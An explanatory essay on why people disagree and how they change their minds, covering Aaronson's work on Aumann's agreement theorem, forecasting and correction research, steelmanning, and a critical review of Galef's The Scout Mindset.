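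Aaronson first suspected that real people disagree because such conversations would take far too long. He proved this wrong in *The Complexity of Agreement*. Two people who meet the premises will agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however much each of them knows. In a later interview, The Philosophical Muser's *An Evening With The Philosophical Muser #9*, he gave the example that agreeing within 10 percentage points at least 90% of the time takes at most about 1,000 messages, and probably far fewer. By the same formula, agreeing within 5 points could take four times as many.

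The proof tracks the variance of each person's credence, meaning how widely it varies across the possible states of the world. As long as the two credences have at least a probability δ of differing by ε or more, each message raises the variance of the listener's credence by at least δε². Because a credence lies between 0 and 1, its variance can't exceed 1, so the disagreement must fall below that level after a limited number of messages.

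The reasoning needed to reach agreement is a bigger obstacle than the length of the conversation. Aaronson also showed that people with limited computing power could imitate the conversation, but the work grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). For the 10-point example, that expression equals a billion. He concedes that the procedure isn't practical, so people who still disagree can't blame a lack of time to talk, though they can still say the reasoning is too hard.

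### Why people go on disagreeing

Real arguments look very different from those the theorem describes. In Aaronson's paper, Bob gives useful quantum computers by 2050 a 5% chance, and Alice replies that she thinks it is 90%. Most people in her position would hope to move Bob to 10% or 15%, but under the theorem's premises, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average. The economist Robin Hanson had shown that people who meet those premises can't predict the direction of their next disagreement. They also can't predict which way their own credences will move on average, because if they could, they would have moved them already. Popper, who opposed Bayesianism, similarly argued that nobody can predict future scientific knowledge without already having it.

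Aaronson says the closest he has come to such a conversation is arguing about mathematics at a blackboard, where two people can switch sides within five minutes and keep arguing just as fiercely.

All three premises fail in ordinary life. People dismiss evidence they dislike, and they doubt one another's honesty, sometimes with good reason. A reader asked in the comments on Aaronson's *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem* whether two people could simply follow the procedure for an election forecast. Aaronson replied that they could try, and asked how often the conditions hold in practice. The proof is sound, and a team has formalised it in the proof-checking language Lean.

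On a 2022 podcast from Stanford Graduate School of Business, Aumann gave a simpler reason for disagreement, which is that people are striving toward different goals. His theorem doesn't cover such cases. Two people who think rain is equally likely can still disagree about taking an umbrella if one minds getting wet more.

Much of the criticism concerns the shared prior, which bears on whether you should favour your own beliefs just because they're yours, a question Galef and Aaronson discussed on the show. Hanson and his fellow economist Tyler Cowen had argued that you shouldn't. In their view, being born as Alice is one more fact that Alice has learned. If she sets aside that fact and everything she has learned since, she returns to the same starting point as Bob.

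In his paper, Aaronson had called the assumption of a shared prior "fundamentally misguided". He argued that children at Sunday school aren't updating a prior over all possible religions, because the lessons partly create their priors. He also thought a person's prior is part of who they are. His example was Shakespeare's Caesar, who goes out on the Ides of March because a man who expected to be killed wouldn't be Caesar. By the 2015 talk, he was giving Cowen and Hanson more credit. He told the students that unless they were objectively smarter or more observant than the people around them, their opinions got "no special epistemic protection".

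The later answer seems better. Caesar's prior explains why he went out, but it gave him no reason to think he was safe. The philosopher David Christensen gives a more ordinary example, in which two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other $45. Neither should be more confident in a figure just because they produced it. One of them could fairly stick to their own figure if they had used a calculator or the other had been drinking, but those reasons would convince a bystander too. Politics is harder, because people decide who is well informed partly by checking who agrees with them.

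### People who changed their minds

Razib Khan listed 28 views he had changed in ten years. Rationally Speaking (2019) calls him an exception among public intellectuals, who rarely talk about what they got wrong. Whether 28 is a lot depends on how many opinions he has and how firmly he held them. Someone who holds 300 opinions with 90% confidence should expect about 30 to be false, and probably hasn't looked for errors if they have never found one. Galef and Pigliucci had already discussed their own changed views in their farewell episode.

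Kelsey Piper had to revise her views on COVID much faster. The notes to Rationally Speaking's *How to reason about covid* (2021) link to a "mea culpa" thread that she posted in March 2020, only weeks into the pandemic. Galef also asked her about the evidence for particular drugs, including fluvoxamine, a cheap antidepressant that Piper had just called a promising treatment. In a large trial in Brazil, 11% of patients on the drug needed hospital care or a long stay in an emergency unit, compared with 16% on a placebo. Calling it promising was fair in August 2021 but would have been too strong two years later. The US regulator declined to authorise the drug in 2022, and two American trials published in 2023 found that it didn't speed recovery.

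McRaney's 2016 episode was about people who had given up strong convictions. When he interviewed Galef for You Are Not So Smart, he was puzzled that people could give up one core belief and keep others that seemed to depend on it. Galef said that changing one belief doesn't immediately update all the others, as it would in a Bayes net (a network of linked probabilities), because that would take the brain far too much computation. McRaney thought this was why catching someone in a contradiction about the Bible is unlikely to change their view of same-sex marriage. When a decision depends on a belief, Galef asks herself where she got the belief and whether she still trusts the source.

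McRaney's book *How Minds Change* (2022) tells the story of Charlie Veitch, a well-known British believer that the September 11 attacks were an inside job. In 2011 the BBC took him and several other believers to the United States to meet demolition experts, architects and relatives of the dead. Veitch changed his mind, but his companions didn't. McRaney thinks this was largely because Veitch had begun to find friends in another group and had less to lose by leaving. One man's story can't establish that explanation, but his companions' reactions show that the evidence wasn't enough on its own.

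Change My View, Kal Turnbull's Reddit forum, records many more cases. Users post an opinion, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to anyone who changes their view, even slightly. The forum had over 520,000 members when Turnbull appeared on Behavioral Grooves' *Changing the World One View at a Time*. The computer scientist Chenhao Tan and colleagues used it as a natural experiment, and McRaney covered their work in You Are Not So Smart's *Change My View*. They found that arguments were more persuasive when they used different words from the original post, perhaps because they brought in something new. They also found that posters who wrote "I" were easier to persuade than those who wrote "we". The forum requires posters to be open to changing their view, so people who aren't may respond differently.

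### What the experiments found

*Small steps to accuracy* (2020), by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, provides the best evidence on how forecasters update. It analysed over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions from the Good Judgment Project's tournament. The most accurate forecasters updated often and by small amounts. Less skilled forecasters tended to restate their first forecast or to make rare, large changes.

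Making more small changes won't necessarily make a forecaster accurate. The frequent updaters also looked at more information and scored higher on open-mindedness. Forecasters who made small changes owed their advantage to better first estimates, which needed less correction. Stronger evidence that small updates help comes from the project's randomly assigned training, which improved accuracy partly by making updates smaller, according to one analysis.

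Bayes' rule also sometimes requires a large update. A forecaster who gave a president a 10% chance of leaving office this year should go far above 15% when she hears that the president has resigned. If she keeps making small updates in the same direction, she is probably reacting too little to each piece of news. Forecasts with deadlines are an exception. The chance that something will happen by December should fall a little with each week that passes without it, because there was always some chance that it would happen that week and send the forecast to 100%.

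People usually care more about their political beliefs than forecasters do about which way a bond yield moves, and for some years researchers thought that correcting those beliefs could backfire. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found that some conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction after they read a correction. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that backfired. People mostly moved towards the facts, including facts awkward for their own side. All four researchers later worked together on corrections of Donald Trump's claims. His supporters accepted the corrections but liked him about as much as before, which fits Galef's point that a change in one belief often fails to spread to others.

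Conspiracy theories are a harder test. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a theory they believed and their evidence for it. A chatbot then answered that evidence over three rounds, while a control group chatted with it about something unrelated. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months. A 20% fall takes someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, so the typical participant became less sure but didn't abandon the theory.

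People also update on false evidence. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, and the techniques that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. A claim from a system built to persuade is weak evidence if the system would have made it whether or not it was true.

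## Steelmanning and the argument of The Scout Mindset

Evidence can settle a disagreement only if each side knows what the other is claiming. People who want to treat an opponent fairly can work out the opponent's claim in several ways, which give different results.

### Charity, steelmanning and the ideological Turing test

Suppose a man at a council meeting says nobody should build flats on his street. Under the *principle of charity*, a listener chooses the most reasonable reading of what he said. He probably means the ten-storey block the council is considering, and wouldn't mind if a neighbour converted her attic.

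*Steelmanning* means stating the strongest version of a view one disagrees with before answering it. For example, the strongest case against a proposed building might be that the sewers are nearly full and a large building is hard to undo, so the council should wait until it has laid a bigger pipe. Someone who opposes the building may never have considered this argument.

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the *ideological Turing test*, which a person passes by stating an opponent's view so well that its holders take the speaker for one of their own. The name comes from Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a human in conversation. Someone who stood up among the man's neighbours and talked about sewers would probably fail, because the neighbours talk about parking and about a developer who broke his promises on the last site.

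A council deciding whether to approve the block should look for the steelman, since full sewers are a problem whoever points them out. But if it answers only the steelman, the man may be just as angry after it lays a bigger pipe. To learn why he objects, the council needs to understand his view well enough to pass the ideological Turing test.

In *Julia Galef on Openness, Bias, and Rationality*, the physicist Sean Carroll asked Galef for practical hints on reasoning better. One of her suggestions was to understand opponents well enough to explain their views without anyone noticing that she doesn't share them. This is the ideological Turing test, though she doesn't call it that. She doesn't use the word "steelman" there either, although a reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten has called her "practically the patron saint of steelmanning". Her example of failing the test is a liberal blogger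 who told conservatives that their views made sense to liberals, then explained, more or less, that conservatives think the best thing in life is for rich people to get richer.

She also suggests naming some reasonable critics of one's own politics, job or way of life. Everyone has foolish critics, but a person who can't name any reasonable ones probably hasn't looked for them.

### Disagreeing about cannibalism

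Galef herself had trouble understanding Michael Sandel when they argued about human dignity and consensual cannibalism in *The moral limits of markets / The problem with meritocracy (Michael Sandel)* (2020). She raised this problem with Jonathan Haidt in *Understanding moral disagreements (Jonathan Haidt)* (2021).

A listener recounts what she told Haidt in *Remarks on morality, shuddering, judging, friendship and the law*. Sandel had said that he thought consensual cannibalism was immoral but didn't want to ban it. "I don't even know what people are talking about," she said, when they call something immoral but don't want legal pressure against it. Sandel had also asked whether the idea made her cringe, and she thought she could cringe at something without condemning it.

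Most people do talk this way about some things. The same essay gives the example of cheating on a partner, which people may all agree is wrong without wanting the law involved. Its author thinks Galef and Sandel mean the same thing by "immoral" but disagree about whether a world where people consensually eat each other is worse. That seems plausible, although the author relied on Galef's description and hadn't heard the argument itself.

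Haidt's own explanation comes from his moral foundations theory, which compares moral concerns to taste buds that everyone shares, even though cuisines differ between cultures. The foundations include care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, which covers the feeling that some acts degrade the body even if they hurt nobody. In Haidt's view, American liberals rely mostly on care, with some help from fairness and liberty. Consensual cannibalism violates sanctity, so someone who looks only for harm will miss Sandel's objection to it. Outside the Beltway's *Why Moral Persuasion is So Hard* quotes Haidt at length from the transcript.

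The theory has critics, and some of the site's readers complained that the evidence for it is patchy. Even if it is correct, it explains why people feel an act is wrong without showing whether they are right. Galef and Haidt argued about whether liberals should learn to think like conservatives, which goes further than being able to describe conservative thinking.

Haidt also told Galef about research in which people tried to persuade the other side. They failed when they argued from their own moral concerns, but did better after they learned about the theory and could, for instance, defend environmental policy by appealing to loyalty. Understanding opponents is therefore useful, but just as useful to someone who has no intention of learning anything from them.

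A steelman would have served Galef badly here. By her standards, the strongest objection to consensual cannibalism is probably that poor or depressed people might agree to it under pressure. She could have weighed that easily, because it is about harm. But someone who thinks the act violates human dignity would still object even if nobody were pressured.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel raised a similar worry in episode 196, in 2017, when he argued that it is bad to interpret people charitably. Earlier that year he had written about the history of philosophy, where charitable readers tend to explain away whatever seems strange in an old text and end up with an author who agrees with them. The danger is greater with steelmanning, because a steelman is supposed to improve on the original.

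How much this matters depends on the reader's existing bias. A scholar who has spent twenty years on Kant is likely to be too kind to him, while a voter listening to the other party's candidate is likely to be too harsh, so a charitable reading may be more accurate than the voter's first impression.

### The argument of the book

*The Scout Mindset* came out in April 2021, two months after the Haidt episode, and is about wanting to be accurate. Galef calls reasoning to defend a belief *soldier mindset* and reasoning to find out what is true *scout mindset*. She took the soldier image from ordinary speech, in which people shoot down arguments and concede points as if ceding territory. A scout's job is to make a map, and a scout who hopes to find a bridge over the river still doesn't draw one that isn't there.

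One of her examples of a soldier is Earl Warren, who was California's attorney general in early 1942 and wanted to intern Japanese Americans. When someone pointed out that there had been no sign of sabotage, he took this as further proof that Japanese Americans were planning it in secret. Sabotage would also have confirmed his view, so nothing could have counted against it.

Galef used to think that training in logic and probability would cure this, but she gave up the idea after years of watching people use lists of fallacies only on their opponents. A graph by Dan Kahan of Yale, which she calls "the graph of despair", also suggests that knowledge doesn't protect people. As she remembers it, 30 to 40% of both liberals and conservatives with little scientific knowledge accept that humans are warming the climate. Among the most knowledgeable, nearly all liberals accept it, but only about 20%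 of conservatives do. Galef's explanation is that knowledgeable people follow politics more closely, and so care more about giving their side's answer. She thinks this more likely than the common conclusion that intelligence makes people better at fooling themselves.

If the problem is motivation, it matters what people get out of soldier mindset. Galef lists comfort, self-esteem, morale, persuading others, looking good and fitting in. Matuschak, in *The Scout Mindset*, finds this the most interesting part of Galef's approach, because writers on rationality often assume people will think clearly once someone explains their biases to them.

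Galef then argues that people overrate these benefits. The comfort of a false belief is immediate, while the harm comes later and is spread over many decisions. Each excuse also strengthens the habit of making excuses, and there is usually another way to feel better. Galef once spent a week telling herself that she didn't need to apologise to a friend, because the friend probably hadn't noticed and had probably forgiven her already. When she imagined how she would apologise if she had to, it seemed bearable, and she could then admit that she owed the apology.

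Scott Alexander retells this story in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* and finds such advice a little facile at times. The advice works best when the feared truth is easy to fix. Someone who suspects they chose the wrong career twenty years ago will find it harder to draft a comforting plan.

Galef also argues that accuracy helps people get what they want, even when they are sure which side they are on. The Humane League, an animal rights group, used to picket laboratories. When it checked the results, it found that the protests rarely worked and saved few animals when they did. It switched to pressuring agricultural companies and helped far more animals.

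Galef argues that start-up founders don't need to be overconfident, even though about 90% of start-ups fail and investors like confidence. Jeff Bezos gave Amazon a 30% chance of success, and Elon Musk gave SpaceX less than 10%. Vitalik Buterin said he had never been fully confident in cryptocurrency, and his Rationally Speaking episode that year covered his honesty as a leader. A founder can give a company poor odds and still be right to start it, since a 10% chance of making a hundred times one's money is a good bet. But these people all succeeded, so they can't show whether realistic founders do better than deluded ones. Alexander added Sam Bankman-Fried, who had put his own chances at 20 to 25%, and two years later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

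Galef suggests thought experiments for catching soldier mindset in oneself. Someone judging a scandal in their own party can imagine the same scandal in the other party. Someone defending the status quo can imagine that the alternative was already in place, and someone reading a study can imagine that it had found the opposite. Alexander counts these tests among the book's new ideas. He believes in open debate, but was furious when Harvard hosted a conference on the risks of home schooling, until he noticed that this was the sort of event he was supposed to tolerate. He also points out that the test for studies has limits, since a study that finds telepathy deserves more suspicion than one that doesn't.

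The end of the book is about identity. A belief has become part of someone's identity when criticism of it feels like a personal attack, and Galef has seen this happen with programming languages. The investor Paul Graham recommends letting as few things as possible into one's identity. Galef tried this and found herself explaining that she wasn't an effective altruist but worked with, supported and agreed with people who were. She now prefers to hold an identity lightly, which means using the label while keeping track of where she and the group differ. One man she interviewed still calls himself a feminist, but no longer feels he has to join every online argument about feminism.

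Galef's story about the pastor Joshua Harris develops the point she made to David McRaney about linked beliefs. Harris wrote *I Kissed Dating Goodbye*, a bestseller that told young Christians not to date, and for years he dismissed readers who said it had hurt them. Then he realised he had mishandled a case of sexual abuse in his congregation. He had believed that well-meaning people don't cause harm, and he could take the complaints about his book seriously only after he gave up that belief.

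### Objections from the guests

Galef told Carroll she claims only that people would benefit from seeking the truth somewhat more than they do by default. Nobody has shown, she said, that everyone is always better off seeing it. Carroll objected that an army needs more soldiers than scouts, and that soldiers who stop to debate the war will lose it. Galef replied that "scout" and "soldier" describe only how people decide what to believe. An entrepreneur can choose a plan, stick to it until the quarterly meeting, and reconsider it then, or earlier if sales are surprisingly low.

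Dan Sperber's theory that reason evolved for arguing is a deeper objection. He and Galef discussed it in Rationally Speaking's *Dan Sperber on "The Argumentative Theory of reason"* (2015). In *The Function of Reason*, Sperber says that great discoveries owed a lot to luck, and that their discoverers then used reason to defend them.

The theory still allows for reasoning to help people find the truth. According to You Are Not So Smart, Sperber's co-author Hugo Mercier holds that people evolved to evaluate arguments as well as to produce them. In a group, one person's bias can correct another's. David Moshman and Molly Geil tested this in 1998 with a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule. 9% of people working alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups of five or six.

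Galef accepts part of this. She argues in the book that soldier mindset was more useful in small bands with simpler problems, and she told Carroll that people can use reasoning for any end, whatever they usually use it for. But Sperber's theory makes one of her hints, looking for good critics, seem more important than the others. If people are poor at finding flaws in their own views and good at finding them in other people's, critics should help more than private thought experiments.

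In episode 188, Robert Kurzban defended self-deception on the grounds that people who sincerely overrate themselves can be more convincing than people who lie. For example, an applicant who mistakenly believes she is fluent in German may get a job that a more realistic applicant wouldn't, but then struggle when she has to speak German at work. This fits Galef's claim that the benefits of self-deception come early and the harms come later. It doesn't show that the harms are always greater, since the applicant might learn German on the job.

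Galef gives a more general reply in a passage of the book that Bates quotes. She says that people's happiness now depends much less than their ancestors' did on accepting the life and social group they were born into. People who can move, retrain or find new friends benefit more from seeing their situation accurately, and have less to lose by disagreeing with their neighbours. Bates finds this persuasive but doubts that scouting was ever useless, since hunter-gatherers had to find food. The reply is also weaker for people who can't easily leave, such as teenagers in strict religious families.

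Carroll mentioned that he and the philosopher David Chalmers have argued about consciousness without either changing his view at all. Galef said that ten years earlier she would have found it less plausible that two smart, sincere people could fail to settle a factual question. She now thinks that even perfect scouts might fail, because their priors affect how they read the evidence. This resembles the objection to assuming shared priors in Scott Aaronson's work on Aumann's theorem.

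### Reception

Reviewers mostly liked the book but disagreed about how much it adds. Jon Hersey, in Quillette's *The Scout Mindset* (2021), called it a brisk introduction to habits that people might once have called critical rationalism, the name of Popper's philosophy. deBoer, in *Julia Galef's The Scout Mindset*, praised its clarity and called it "resolutely competent", but left open whether a book should take so few risks. Alexander thought its main contribution was to take the emotional side seriously. He concluded that if clear thinking requires the kind of personal growth that lets people admit they were wrong, it will be as hard to teach as that growth.

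Alexander's readers were harsher. Several said the book contained little they hadn't seen before. One noticed that most of the people in the review who changed their minds, such as a climate sceptic who became an environmental activist, had moved towards the prevailing view. This criticism is fair, because someone who joins the majority may have followed the evidence or given in to pressure, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

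Another reader described being too much of a scout with a young person who kept lying. The reader trusted the young person only slightly less after each lie, wasted a lot of time checking claims, and did better after switching to soldier mindset. But a good scout would have lost trust much faster, and could reasonably have stopped listening to the liar because checking took so much time.

Others complained that the book offers little experimental proof. It relies heavily on stories, and those about people who benefited from changing their minds leave out people who did so and regretted it. One of Alexander's readers approved of the lack of psychology studies, presumably because so many have failed to replicate.

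### Research on open-minded thinking

At least one of Galef's thought experiments has good support. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave conflicting studies of the death penalty to its supporters and opponents. People in this situation usually find the study that supports their own side more convincing. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did little good. It helped much more to have them ask whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite, which is almost exactly what Galef recommends.

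Researchers usually measure open-mindedness with the psychologist Jonathan Baron's questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking. Galef pointed out to Carroll that the questionnaire measures what people believe good thinking is, and that they may not practise it. Even so, Uriel Haran, Ilana Ritov and Barbara Mellers found in 2013 that people with higher scores gathered more information before making an estimate, and were more accurate and less overconfident.

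In the Good Judgment Project, the correlation between the questionnaire and accuracy was weak, at about 0.1. That is less than half the correlation for a test of abstract reasoning, and it accounts for only 1% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. The volunteers were probably already more open-minded than most people, which would make the correlation smaller.

Findings conflict on how open-mindedness relates to political disagreement. In 2016 Kahan and Jonathan Corbin found that liberals and conservatives with high scores on actively open-minded thinking disagreed more about climate change than those with low scores. Neil Stenhouse and colleagues didn't find this pattern in a 2018 study. If Kahan and Corbin are right, valuing open-mindedness is no better than scientific knowledge at protecting people from motivated reasoning.

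The best evidence that people can learn to look for opposing evidence comes from a 2019 field study by Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge. They gave 290 graduate students a single session of training against confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Before or after the training, depending on the timetable, the students also solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. They didn't know the two were connected. Students who trained first were less likely to choose the worse option, which seemed better only if they didn't look for missing evidence. But none of the students had friends or a reputation to lose over the answer, and Galef thinks such pressures are a large part of why people reason like soldiers.
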